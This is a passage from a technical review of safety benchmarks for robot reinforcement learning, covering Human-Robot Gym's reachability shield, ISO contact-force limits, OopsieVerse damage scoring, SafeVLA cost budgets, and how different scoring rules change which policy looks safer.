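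Contact with a stationary robot counts as safe, but it can still be dangerous. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that if a robot clamps someone against a wall, they may be unable to escape even after it stops. A person could also walk into a sharp tool on a stationary arm.

### The arms, the tasks and the recorded people

The benchmark runs on MuJoCo and includes seven robot arms and eight tasks. In the experiments, the policy controls a Schunk arm with four numbers, three for the movement of its hand and one for the gripper. The program then calculates the joint positions. The gripper always points down.

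| Task | Contact with the person | Recordings of people |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Robot must stop first | 12 |
| Pick and place | Robot must stop first | 12 |
| Object inspection | Robot must stop first | 8 |
| Collaborative lifting | Robot must stop first | 9 |
| Robot-to-human handover | Allowed at 5 mm/s | 15 |
| Human-to-robot handover | Allowed at 5 mm/s | 11 |
| Collaborative hammering | Robot must stop first | 11 |
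| Collaborative stacking | Robot must stop first | 8 |

Thumm and colleagues recorded people with motion capture as they did each task. The robot may not be ready to hand something over when the recording reaches that point, so the simulated person sometimes has to wait. The program then plays a short stretch of the recording forwards and backwards at varying speeds until the robot has done its part. Freezing the recording would look unnatural, and looping it would make the person jump from one position to another. The simulated person still doesn't dodge the robot or hesitate when it comes close.

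### How the shield decides when to stop

Both studies use a shield based on reachability analysis, which calculates every position that the person and the robot could reach in a given time. In the 2022 version, the policy chooses a new target for the arm's joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the movement every 4 milliseconds:

1. It plans a movement from the arm's current position to the policy's target.
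2. It takes the next short step of that movement and adds a complete stopping manoeuvre, which brakes the arm along the same path.
3. It works out all the space that each part of the person's body could occupy before the arm has stopped. It does the same for each link of the arm.
4. If the two can't overlap at any time before the stop, the arm takes the short step. The shield keeps the stopping manoeuvre in reserve.
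5. If they could overlap, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. It can resume once the shield verifies a new movement.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a verified stop is available afterwards, so it always has a safe way to stop. The shield allows for every movement the person could make up to a maximum speed, so it doesn't need to predict what they will do.

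The shield speeds up the calculation by representing limbs and robot links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. One check takes about 0.5 milliseconds. Checking more than once per action makes the shield less restrictive, because with a single check it would have to allow for everything the person might do during the whole 200-millisecond action as well as during the stop.

### A worked stopping distance

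Thumm and Althoff limit each joint to 2 radians per second. In an emergency stop, a joint can decelerate at up to 10 rad/s², and the deceleration can build up at 400 rad/s³. For one joint at full speed:

stopping time = 2 / 10 + 10 / 400 = 0.225 s

angle covered = ½ × 2 × 0.225 = 0.225 rad

If the robot's hand is 0.8 m from that joint, it travels 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.18 m before it stops. The shield assumes that a person can move at 2 m/s, so the person could cover 0.45 m in the same time. If the hand and the person are moving straight towards each other, the shield has to start stopping the robot while they are still at least 0.18 + 0.45 = 0.63 m apart. Sensing errors and the few milliseconds between checks add a little to this distance.

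At half the joint speed, the stop takes 0.125 s and the required gap falls to 0.30 m, so a slow robot can work much closer to someone. For ordinary movements, the arm uses gentler acceleration and jerk limits of 2 rad/s² and 15 rad/s³. If it also braked that gently, a stop from full speed would take 1.13 s and the gap would have to be more than 3 m.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the person moves no faster than the assumed speed. In the example, someone reaching towards the arm at 3 m/s covers 0.675 m during the stop, 22 cm more than the shield allows for. It is also unclear which speed to assume. Thumm and Althoff take 2 m/s from the safety standard ISO 13855, while a later version of the shield uses 1.6 m/s from the same standard.

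The shield also requires the position of every part of the person's body, measured to within a known error. Motion capture provides this in a laboratory. Light curtains could replace it, but the robot would have to move more cautiously. The 2022 version assumes that the arm follows its planned stop exactly, which would not hold if the brakes were worn or the load were unexpectedly heavy.

The guarantee covers only contact with people. To keep the arm from hitting fixed objects or itself, *Human-Robot Gym* checks each action before it starts and, if the action would cause a collision, tries random replacements until it finds one that wouldn't.

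### Training with and without the shield

Only the 2022 study compares learning with and without the shield. Its six-jointed arm stands on a table and has to reach a target position while a recorded person walks up and uses a wrench. The arm learns with Soft Actor-Critic, the baseline from the TIAGo experiments, and a technique that also treats positions the arm reached as if they had been its targets. Training lasted 6,000 episodes of up to 100 actions each.

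| Experiment | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | Episodes with a critical collision | About 20% | 0 |
| Random targets | Success at the end | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person blocks the direct route | Episodes with a critical collision | Nearly all in the first half of training, about 25% in the second | 0 |
| Person blocks the direct route | Task | Did not learn to reach the target | Learned to go around the person |

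With random targets, the shield prevented the critical collisions without lowering the final success rate, although the unshielded robot learned slightly faster. About 10 percent of the shielded robot's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which counts as a safe collision but a failed task. Another 25 percent ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target.

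When the person blocked the direct route, the shield also helped the robot learn. A collision ends the episode, so the unshielded robot rarely got far enough to find a way around them.

The reward may have made things harder for the unshielded robot. The robot loses 1 point per action until it reaches the target, so a crash that ends the episode early also ends the losses. Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty for collisions, as well as faster control, but neither helped. They didn't test a Lagrangian method or any other constrained method, so the comparison only shows the benefit of a shield over ordinary reinforcement learning.

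### Results on the benchmark

In the 2023 experiments, every policy trained with the shield. The results are success rates and rewards, with no counts of safe or critical contacts, so the benchmark ranks policies by how well they work under a fixed safety system. A policy that constantly relies on the shield could rank above one that keeps the robot away from people.

Thumm and colleagues tested six of the eight tasks with five seeds each. The robot learned to reach and to pick and place. It had partial success at lifting an object together with a person and at handing an object over, but it failed to learn to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with a person. Many tasks give a reward only on success, which an untrained robot hardly ever achieves. Starting episodes partway through a successful demonstration helped, and on some tasks so did rewarding actions close to those of a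 hand-written controller. With both, the robot succeeded in nearly 100 percent of pick-and-place episodes, more often than the controller itself.

In a separate test on the lifting task, policies trained on seven recordings of people succeeded only slightly less often on two new recordings than on those seven.

Even when emergency stops prevent every collision, frequent stops waste time and can make people nearby uncomfortable. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first tried subtracting reward for each stop. On Safety Gym's Button task with the Point robot, a penalty of 0.01 made no difference. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot avoided triggering the shield above all else and did much worse at the task.

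Their alternative checks the whole action before it begins. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the program replaces it with a verified action, either a random one or one that ends nearby. Combined with the shield, this method gave zero violations and few emergency stops. Like ATACOM, the shield relies on a model of how the robot and obstacles can move. The methods in the SB-TRPO comparison did not have such a model.

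### Industrial limits on force and pressure

Factories already let some robots touch people at more than 5 mm/s. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits on force, pressure and speed for robots that work alongside people. The limits depend on the body part and on whether the contact is transient, where the robot pushes a body part that can move away, or quasi-static, where it clamps the body part in place. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, which concentrate force on a small area, and force limits matter most for broad or padded surfaces.

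Most of the specification's content is now part of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the standard's 2025 revision made force limiting a requirement for applications that rely on it. The table of limits for each body region is in an informative annex, which offers guidance rather than requirements. ANSI still sells the 2016 document in its *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package*, alongside both parts of the new standard. Part 1 excludes service robots that deal with the public and consumer robots for the home, so it wouldn't cover a household robot that carries drinks.

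*Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robotic hands, describes most of the contact limits as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from earlier literature. It also reports that the limits depend heavily on the shape of the object. At the shoulder muscle, the threshold for an impact was about 272 newtons with a cylinder but 168 with a wedge. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) raises the further question of whether safety should mean avoiding only injury or also pain and discomfort.

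### A shield that permits faster contact

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, replaced the fixed contact speed with energy limits. Their shield checks whether a contact is possible and whether it could clamp the person against the surroundings or between two robot links. Clamping is impossible, for example, if the gap is wider than the body part or the robot is moving away from the surface. The arm then has to keep its energy below the limit for that body part and type of contact. Some of the limits, in joules, are:

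| Body part | Clamped, blunt | Clamped, edge | Free to move, blunt | Free to move, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.375 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

An edge on a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could safely touch a free hand at up to 0.43 m/s, but a clamped hand at only 0.1 m/s. The 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2 treats 0.25 m/s as safe for any contact, but at that speed the same arm would have 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, which would exceed the limit for the face.

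The limits are based on different kinds of harm. The limits for blunt contact come from the ISO draft and relate to pain, while those for sharp contact with a free body part come mostly from a study of skin injuries. This may explain why the limit for a free hand is 2.0 joules with a wedge but only 0.49 joules with a blunt surface. The sharp-contact limits are based on the assumption that human skin resembles the dew claws used in the injury study.

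To measure how much the shield slows the robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people on five tasks and simulated an arm moving between two points beside them. They compared how far it got with how far it would have got with no safety system. With a blunt tool, the averages were:

| Safety system | Share of the unrestricted movement |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone enters a fixed zone | 6.8% |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
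| Stop just before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| Energy limits, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| Energy limits, with clamping detected | 92.6% |

On the physical robot, the full system reached 93.7 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for stopping just before contact. The arm followed a fixed route in these tests, so they don't show how well a learned policy would do.

The researchers also pressed the arm against a force sensor, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. To test contact with a body part that is free to move, they had the arm strike a pendulum, and the pendulum's energy also stayed below the limit. The pendulum test is weaker than they suggest, because the pendulum may absorb only some of the robot's energy. Conservation of energy implies that the pendulum's energy can't exceed the robot's, but they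 argue the reverse.

This version of the shield assumes that people don't move into a painful contact themselves. Its guarantee covers the initial impact but not the continued pressure of clamping, so the robot needs a separate system that reacts to contact to handle clamping.

### Learned policies that touch people

*ContactRL* (2025) applies an energy limit to a learned policy for taking objects from a person's hand. Its shield treats the robot's hand as a 0.93 kg mass and limits its kinetic energy to 0.30 joules, which allows speeds up to 0.80 m/s. This limit is meant to keep the contact force below 50 newtons. In 360 handovers with a physical robot, the measured forces stayed below 10 newtons.

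The energy limit alone doesn't guarantee 50 newtons, because the force also depends on how stiff the contact is. ISO's draft converts one into the other with

force = √(2 × stiffness × energy)

At a contact energy of 0.30 joules, the force stays below 50 newtons only if the stiffness is below about 4,200 newtons per metre. At 75,000 newtons per metre, the force would be 212 newtons. The handover trials are therefore better evidence about soft, slow contacts like those tested than about a hard impact at the permitted speed.

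*Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) limits power as well as energy. It scales down the policy's commands by a factor between 0 and 1, so the robot can keep pushing on a surface or a person, but more gently.

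## OopsieVerse: scoring the damage a contact causes

A robot can't wipe a counter, pick up an egg or open a microwave without touching it, so *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much damage each contact does. A gentle enough touch adds no cost. If every step of contact added one unit of cost, as touching a pillar does in Safety Gym, the cost of wiping a counter would mostly measure how long the robot wiped.

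The OopsieVerse benchmark has 32 household tasks in two simulators, OmniGibson, which runs on Nvidia's Omniverse platform, and RoboCasa, which runs on MuJoCo. Robin Lab's online task list, *OopsieBench*, gives the kinds of damage possible in 13 of the OmniGibson tasks. All 13 can involve mechanical damage, two can also involve heat damage, and three can also involve water damage.

Most of the tasks have a shortcut that causes damage. In one, the robot has to put a cereal box on a shelf that also holds bottles, a wineglass and a box of crackers. It can make room by pushing a bottle, or it can take more care and push the crackers. In another, it has to put a plate on a mat, and the fastest way is to drop the plate.

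### Health from 100 to 0

Every tracked object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100. Damage lowers the health permanently, and at 0 the object counts as completely damaged. If an object has several rigid parts, each part has its own health, and the object's health is the lowest of these. Health doesn't affect the physics, so a plate with a health of 0 still moves like an intact one.

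At each physics step, the program reads the contact forces on a part and the part's acceleration. It splits each force into a component along the direction of acceleration and a component at right angles to it, then adds up the sizes of each kind:

load = α × force along + β × force across

damage = scale × max(0, load − threshold)

The component of the force along the acceleration represents impacts. When a plate lands on a counter, the counter pushes up on it and slows it down, so the force and the acceleration both point up. The component perpendicular to the acceleration represents sustained pressure. The weights α and β account for objects that withstand one better than the other, such as a paper cup, which survives a fall more easily than a squeeze.

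For an invented object with α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 50 N and a scale of 0.2, a contact with 80 N along and 40 N across gives

load = 1 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 100 N

damage = 0.2 × (100 − 50) = 10

and the object's health falls from 100 to 90. A gentler contact with 30 N along and 20 N across has a load of 40 N. That is below the threshold, so it does no damage however long it lasts.

Above the threshold, the program subtracts damage at every physics step, so longer contacts do more damage. Ten steps of the harder contact would reduce the health to 0. The formula doesn't include the length of a step, so halving the step length would double the damage from a steady press unless the scale were also halved. The forces also depend on each engine's contact settings, and Balaji and colleagues don't report a comparison of the same contact in both simulators.

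The split between the two kinds of force has a weakness of its own. It uses the direction of the acceleration but not its size. Suppose a gripper squeezes the invented object with 60 N from each side. The two forces don't cancel, because the program adds their sizes. If the object trembles slightly along the line of the squeeze, all 120 N count as impact, and the damage is 14 per step. If it trembles at right angles to that line, the load is only 60 N and the damage is 2. The squeeze is the same in both cases. (The code may treat nearly motionless parts separately, but the formula doesn't.)

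OopsieVerse also uses a threshold and a scale to score damage from heat and water, which only OmniGibson simulates. The robot tolerates temperatures from −20 to 40 degrees and loses one point per step for each degree outside that range. A laptop can touch 20 particles of liquid without damage and loses 5 points per step for each additional particle.

### Where the thresholds come from

Balaji and colleagues set the values for each object by hand. Some of the mechanical settings are:

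| Object | α (along) | β (across) | Threshold | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.01 | 1.0 | 70 N | 0.2 |
| Microwave | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 N | 1 |
| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 N | 10 |
| Wine bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 N | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 N | 100 |
| Wineglass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 N | 100 |
| Default | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 N | 0.1 |

The plate has the same weights and threshold as the invented object but a scale 50 times as large. The contact that took 10 points from the invented object would take 500 from the plate, five times its full health. A wine bottle loses all its health if the load exceeds the threshold by 1 N for a single step. Health therefore works almost as a binary measure of whether a fragile object is intact or broken, which is reasonable for glass. The robot's health falls more gradually.

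The threshold is meant to mark the point where a material yields or breaks, but Balaji and colleagues do not report breaking real plates or bottles to check it. Some of the values look doubtful. A beer bottle is set to break at the same load as a wineglass, and at less than a third of the load for a wine bottle. The contact limits for people also have gaps, but they rest partly on measurements of pain and injury.

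Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the model is approximate but say it only has to separate safe from unsafe behaviour. They advise users to start from the settings of a similar object and adjust them. They argue that their experiments show the approximation is good enough. The experiments do show that the health score can steer a robot away from plainly destructive behaviour, but they don't show that a plate breaks at 50 N.

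### Reinforcement learning with a damage penalty

To use health in training, Balaji and colleagues subtract damage from the reward at each step:

reward = task reward − w × total damage

Ray and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of fixed penalty with Safety Gym, because someone has to choose w in advance. An appendix to OopsieVerse explains how total damage could instead be the cost in a constrained Markov decision process, with a budget for lost health, but the experiments don't test a constrained method.

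A *safe completion* is an episode in which the robot finishes the task and every object's health stays above 95. The rule treats each object separately. If three objects lose 4 points each, the episode can still be safe, but if one object loses 6, it can't. The results for three tasks were:

| Task | Starting point | Safe completions without the penalty | Safe completions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
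| Place a plate | Untrained policy | Almost 0% | Over 80% |
| Move a cup of water | Policy that imitates human demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Shelve a cereal box | Policy that imitates human demonstrations | 13% | 33% |

The plate task gives the clearest comparison because PPO trained both policies from scratch and only the penalty differed. The robot starts out holding the plate above the counter and earns more reward the closer the plate gets to its target. Without the penalty, the robot learned to drop the plate, whereas with w = 2 it learned to set it down gently.

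In the cup task, the starting policy had learned from 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe. It always finished the task but did so safely in only a fifth of episodes. The policy then trained with PPO for another 30,000 steps with the damage penalty. If any tracked object's health reached 0, the episode ended with an additional large penalty.

For the cereal box, Balaji and colleagues left the original policy unchanged. It generates each movement from random noise, and they trained a second policy to choose that noise. Damage fell while the completion rate stayed about the same, but two thirds of episodes still didn't end in a safe completion, possibly because this method can only select among movements the original policy already produces.

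Balaji and colleagues report damage only as training curves. They don't say how many training runs each result comes from, so the size of the gains is uncertain, although a rise from almost 0 to over 80 percent is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Filtering demonstrations

The health score can also be used to select training data for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations. The demonstrations came from people who steered the simulated robot remotely. Some operators saw a live health bar for each object, and others saw only the video. Balaji and colleagues trained policies on different selections of the demonstrations for five tasks.

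A policy trained on all the demonstrations of counter wiping finished the task every time, but did so safely in only 35 percent of episodes. On all five tasks, the share of safe completions rose substantially when the policy was trained only on demonstrations by operators who had seen the health bars, or when a program first removed every demonstration in which an object's health had dropped below 95.

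### Tests of large pretrained robot policies

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a large pretrained model. It takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Balaji and colleagues tested Nvidia's GR00T, a model of this kind, without any further training. Here a completion counted as safe only if there was no damage at all:

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
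|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71.25 |
| Open a microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% | 33.55 |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open a single door (RoboCasa) | 92% | 32% | 50.73 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41.48 |
| Move a cup from the counter to a microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.28 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2192 |

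GR00T would score highly on five of these tasks if only completion were recorded, but it completed each one safely in no more than a third of its attempts. On the four RoboCasa tasks, GR00T completed an average of 73 percent of its attempts, and 18 percent safely. Pi0, another vision-language-action model, completed an average of 17.5 percent, and none safely.

The safe completion rate does not reflect damage done in failed attempts. In the cup task, all of GR00T's completed attempts were free of damage, so its completion rate and safe completion rate are equal. But its average health across all attempts was only 29.28. If the completed attempts had a health of 100, the failed ones must have averaged only about 12.

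The stove's reported average health of 0.2192 is probably a fraction, equivalent to 21.92 out of 100. It can't be 0.2192 out of 100, because the 8 percent of attempts without damage would alone bring the average to 8. Every completion rate is a multiple of 4 percent, which fits 25 episodes per task, not the 30 that the paper mentions. With 25 episodes, a completion rate of 4 percent means that one episode was completed.

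The microwave result also depends heavily on the hand-set damage thresholds. People open microwave doors every day without breaking them, and the results don't separate damage to the door from damage to the robot. If either threshold is too low, some of the attempts that GR00T completed but that were scored as damaging would be harmless in a real kitchen.

### Trials on a physical arm

Balaji and colleagues then moved two pairs of policies from OmniGibson to a Franka Panda arm, for the cereal box and for pouring water near a laptop. One policy in each pair had learned from operators without health bars, and the other from the filtered demonstrations. Each policy had ten trials, and the totals for the two tasks were:

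| | Operators without health bars | Filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Completed safely | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Unsafe behaviour | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 75 to 15 percent of trials. The paper calls this a 60 percent reduction, but it is a drop of 60 percentage points, or a reduction of 80 percent. Balaji and colleagues report on their project page that the arm poured further away from the laptop and made room on the shelf by pushing the crackers instead of the glass bottles.

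A physical object has no health reading, so the researchers counted visible events such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop. The trials therefore support the filtering but do not test the damage formula. The policies received object positions instead of camera images. All of them had learned by imitation, so it is still unknown whether the gains from reinforcement learning would carry over to a physical robot.

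### SafeVLA: a budget for unsafe events in simulated homes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model with a cost budget, which the OopsieVerse experiments did not do. Their robot has a mobile base and an arm, and it works in computer-generated homes. It has to find an object, pick one up, or do both in turn. Five kinds of event add cost:

| Event | What adds cost |
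|---|---|
| Corner | A collision in a confined space |
| Blind spot | Hitting an object that the robot saw earlier but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | Disturbing fragile objects close to the one the robot is handling |
| Critical point | Making an unstable object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table |
| Dangerous equipment | Touching a listed hazard, such as a gas canister |

The simulator detects these events with simple tests. For example, it finds unstable objects by giving each object a tiny push and checking whether it moves. Each event adds a cost of 1, and costs of different kinds are summed. Blind spots, fragile collections and critical points involve a sequence of steps, and their cost is counted only at the last step.

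Under these definitions, a robot could bump into a chair in plain view in the middle of a room without the collision counting as unsafe. Such omissions seem to have been rare. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to suggest five more kinds of unsafe event, including any collision with a wall, and found that the original rules already covered at least 95 percent of the events of each kind.

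The starting model, SPOC, had learned by imitation. Zhang and colleagues trained it further with a Lagrangian version of PPO and compared the result with FLaRe, which trains the same model for task success alone. They set the budget for each task at 20 percent of FLaRe's final cost. A variant of FLaRe subtracts the cost from the reward as a fixed penalty. The results, as success rate and then average cost per episode, were:

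| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA had the lowest cost and the highest success rate on all three tasks. The main result, a cost reduction of 83.58 percent, is the fall in the sum of the three costs, so it depends mostly on the last task. A second table in the paper gives SafeVLA's cost on that task as 8.98 instead of 8.08. A budget of 20 percent of FLaRe's test cost would be 8.67, so SafeVLA would be within it at 8.08 but over it at 8.98.

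In another test, Zhang and colleagues chose unfamiliar goals and instructions so that almost every attempt would fail. FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.68, while SafeVLA's was 2.20, partly because SafeVLA's robot often stopped moving after a while if it found no way to do the task. Stopping was sensible there, unlike in Safety Gym, where overcautious policies gave up on goals they could have reached.

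The main difference from a damage score is that the cost used by Zhang and colleagues adds 1 for every event, whether the robot bumps a wall in a corner or knocks a knife off a table. They accept this simplification because severity depends on the setting, and they leave weighted costs to future work. In their breakdown by type of event, corners and blind spots made up 96 percent of FLaRe's cost, so a method can greatly reduce its total by avoiding ordinary bumps. SafeVLA's cost for touching dangerous equipment was 0.065 per episode, compared with 0.020 for FLaRe. These contacts are rare, so the increase may be due to chance, but it conflicts with the claim that SafeVLA improves in every category, which is true only in comparison with SPOC.

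Event rules cover some hazards that a force threshold misses. For example, a light touch on exposed wiring adds 1 to the total in SafeVLA, but OopsieVerse's mechanical model would score it as harmless.

*VLSA* (2025) also objects that a model trained this way has nothing to enforce its limits once it is in use. It proposes a separate layer that applies explicit constraints while the robot runs, much like the action correction in earlier sections. *ShieldVLA* (2026) keeps safety in the training but replaces the Lagrangian penalty. Its model learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe, and is trained to maximize reward when the robot can and to recover when the robot is close to danger. Across five benchmarks, its average cost was 57 percent lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

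## How the choice of scoring rule changes which policy looks safer

The eight benchmarks and experiments in the earlier sections differ in what they score as unsafe and in how much of it a policy may do and still pass:

| Benchmark | Event scored | Does duration or force matter? | Does contact end the episode? | Does training count? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | A step inside a hazard or in contact with an obstacle | Duration | No | Yes, in the cost rate | Average cost of 25 or less |
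| Safety-Gymnasium | Much the same | Duration | No | Not in the main scores | Average cost of 25 or less |
| SB-TRPO | The same as Safety-Gymnasium | Duration in the average cost, neither in the safety probability | No | Only the last 50 episodes | Average cost of 0 |
| GUARD | A step inside a hazard or ghost | Duration | No | Yes, in the cost rate | Average cost of 0 |
| CRAX | Depth inside a round zone, or a step of contact with a solid obstacle | Duration and depth | No, but a fall can | Separately from the wins | Average cost below 25 |
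| TIAGo tasks | A collision or joint-limit violation | Neither | Yes, in the arm tasks | Yes, it is the main count | None |
| Human-Robot Gym | Contact with a person while the robot is moving | Speed | Yes, in the 2022 experiments | Yes, in the 2022 experiments | None |
| OopsieVerse | Damage from force above a threshold | Both | Only if an object's health reaches 0, in one task | Only as curves | Every object's health above 95, or no damage at all |

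Kanwar and colleagues deliberately exclude safety during training from their study of SB-TRPO. They assume training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, where violations do no harm.

### Two policies under the same rules

Suppose two trained policies each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and every step of contact has a cost of 1. Policy A scrapes an obstacle for 300 steps in 5 of the episodes and touches nothing in the other 95. Policy B knocks an obstacle twice in every episode, for one step each time. Their average costs are

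A: 5 × 300 / 100 = 15

B: 100 × 2 / 100 = 2

Both pass a budget of 25, and B looks much safer. But A finishes 95 percent of its episodes without a collision, and B never does. Other rules split the same way:

| Scoring rule | Policy A | Policy B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodic cost | 15 | 2 | B |
| Budget of 25 | Pass | Pass | Neither |
| Budget of 10 | Fail | Pass | B |
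| Average cost of the worst 5 episodes | 300 | 2 | B |
| Collision-free rate | 95% | 0% | A |
| Number of separate contacts | 5 | 200 | A |
| Average cost if the first contact ends the episode | 0.05 | 1 | A |
| Peak force | 10 N | 200 N | A |

If the first contact ends the episode, even the ranking by average cost reverses. Each of A's scrapes adds 1 instead of 300, so A's average falls from 15 to 0.05, while B's falls only from 2 to 1.

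The gap grows if collisions are counted over a fixed number of training steps, as in the TIAGo tasks. Suppose A's scrapes start at step 500 of an episode and B's first knock comes at step 200. Over 2 million training steps, A has about 2,050 episodes, about 103 of which end in a collision. B has 10,000 episodes, all of which end in a collision.

The peak forces are assumed to be 10 newtons when A presses and 200 when B strikes. None of the other rules in the table depends on force, but a damage score does. With OopsieVerse's settings for a plate, A's scraping would do no damage and B's first knock would break the plate. If B hit a person's shoulder, 200 newtons would exceed the impact threshold given earlier for a wedge-shaped tool but not the one for a cylindrical tool.

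Scoring by depth can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the obstacle is a round zone that the robot can pass through. Policy A stays near the edge, nine tenths of the radius from the centre, and policy B passes through the centre. With the depth-based cost of the Goal task in CRAX and a weight of 1, A would incur a cost of 0.1 per step in the zone and B would incur 1, so their average costs would be 1.5 and 2. Tomilin and colleagues square the depth in the Pathway task, which would give averages of 0.15 and 2.

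The better scoring rule depends on the kind of harm. Total contact time is a reasonable measure of wear on a wall or a bumper, and by that measure B is safer. If any touch could break something or injure someone, the share of episodes with a collision matters more, and A is safer. A reader who sees only the average cost can't tell that the two rules rank the policies differently.

### How a low score can mislead

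A robot can get a perfect safety score by standing still. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian policies for the four-legged Doggo robot stayed near the safety budget but made almost no progress on their tasks.

Kanwar and colleagues use a small example to show how CPO can end up with such a policy. A robot first decides whether to enter a second state, where it earns a reward. It then chooses between a harmful action and a safe one. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action. An untrained policy sometimes takes the harmful action, so entering more often would raise its expected cost, and CPO never makes an update that does this. If the untrained policy enters half the time, its return can never exceed half the best possible return, even if its cost falls to zero.

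Episodes that end early also accumulate less cost. In CRAX, the humanoid's episode ends if its torso drops below 1 metre or rises above 2 metres. Suppose the humanoid breaks the speed limit in 5 percent of its steps, at a cost of 1 each time. Over a full episode of 2,000 steps, its cost is 100, four times the budget of 25. If it falls at step 400, its cost is only 20, which is within the budget. The Velocity task, unlike the Pathway task, adds no cost for falling. The fall also cuts off the robot's reward, so a low return would be some sign of the problem. The cost per step is 0.05 in both cases, which makes it a better measure when episodes differ in length.

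The scoring program can also miss a collision because it looks at the wrong moment or at the wrong part of the robot. Both can happen with a simulated arm that Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained to reach past two pillars. The program checks the position of the arm's hand once per action, and the hand can move 5 cm in that time. The pillars have a radius of 3 cm during training. If the hand is just outside a pillar at two successive checks, the midpoint of a straight path between them can be as close to the pillar's centre as

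√(3² − 2.5²) = 1.66 cm

The hand can therefore go 1.3 cm into the pillar without the program recording a collision. The program checks only the hand, so it never records collisions by the elbow or the rest of the arm.

Hao's pillars are not solid, so the hand can reach its goal by going straight through them. The ordinary success rate therefore stays near 100 percent even for a policy that collides in 80 percent of its episodes. Hao reports a safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the hand reaches the goal without a recorded collision. A real pillar would block the arm, so a route that incurs cost on only a few steps in this simulator might be impossible in a real workspace.

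### An arm that can pass through pillars

Hao's study uses a Franka Panda arm with seven joints. The policy chooses how the hand should move, and a standard calculation finds the joint positions. The policy receives the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. It can learn roughly where they stand, because they start from the same places in every episode. It cannot observe their width or their drift of up to 15 mm. At least one pillar blocks the direct route to every goal.

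The reward includes a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. Hao adds a safety term, known as an artificial potential field, that also penalises the hand for being within 8 cm of a pillar's surface:

penalty = 1.5 × ((8 − clearance) / 8)²

The clearance is in centimetres and counts as zero inside the pillar. At a clearance of 4 cm, the penalty is 0.375 per step, already more than the 0.2 for a collision. Without this term, the reward does not depend on the hand's distance from a pillar, as long as the hand stays outside it. A small penalty for every step then favours the shortest route, which passes close to the surface.

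Hao trained the policies with pillars of 3 cm radius and then tested them with wider ones. As an alternative to the safety term, some policies had a collision penalty of 10 instead of 0.2:

| Measure | With the safety term | Without it | Without it, collision penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minimum clearance, 3 cm pillars | 47.9 mm | 9.6 mm | 17.3 mm |
| Collision rate, 3 cm pillars | 0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
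| Safe success rate, 3 cm pillars | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Safe success rate, 4 cm pillars | 94.3% | 32.9% | 55.6% |
| Safe success rate, 5.5 cm pillars | 89.4% | 9.5% | 18.0% |

The first two columns average over 30 seeds and the last over 10. With 3 cm pillars, the safe success rates with and without the safety term are too close to separate statistically. A difference appears with wider pillars, because the policy can't observe their width and follows the same route. A hand that passes 1 cm from a pillar and one that passes 5 cm away both score as collision-free, but only the second would still miss the pillar if its radius grew by 2 cm.

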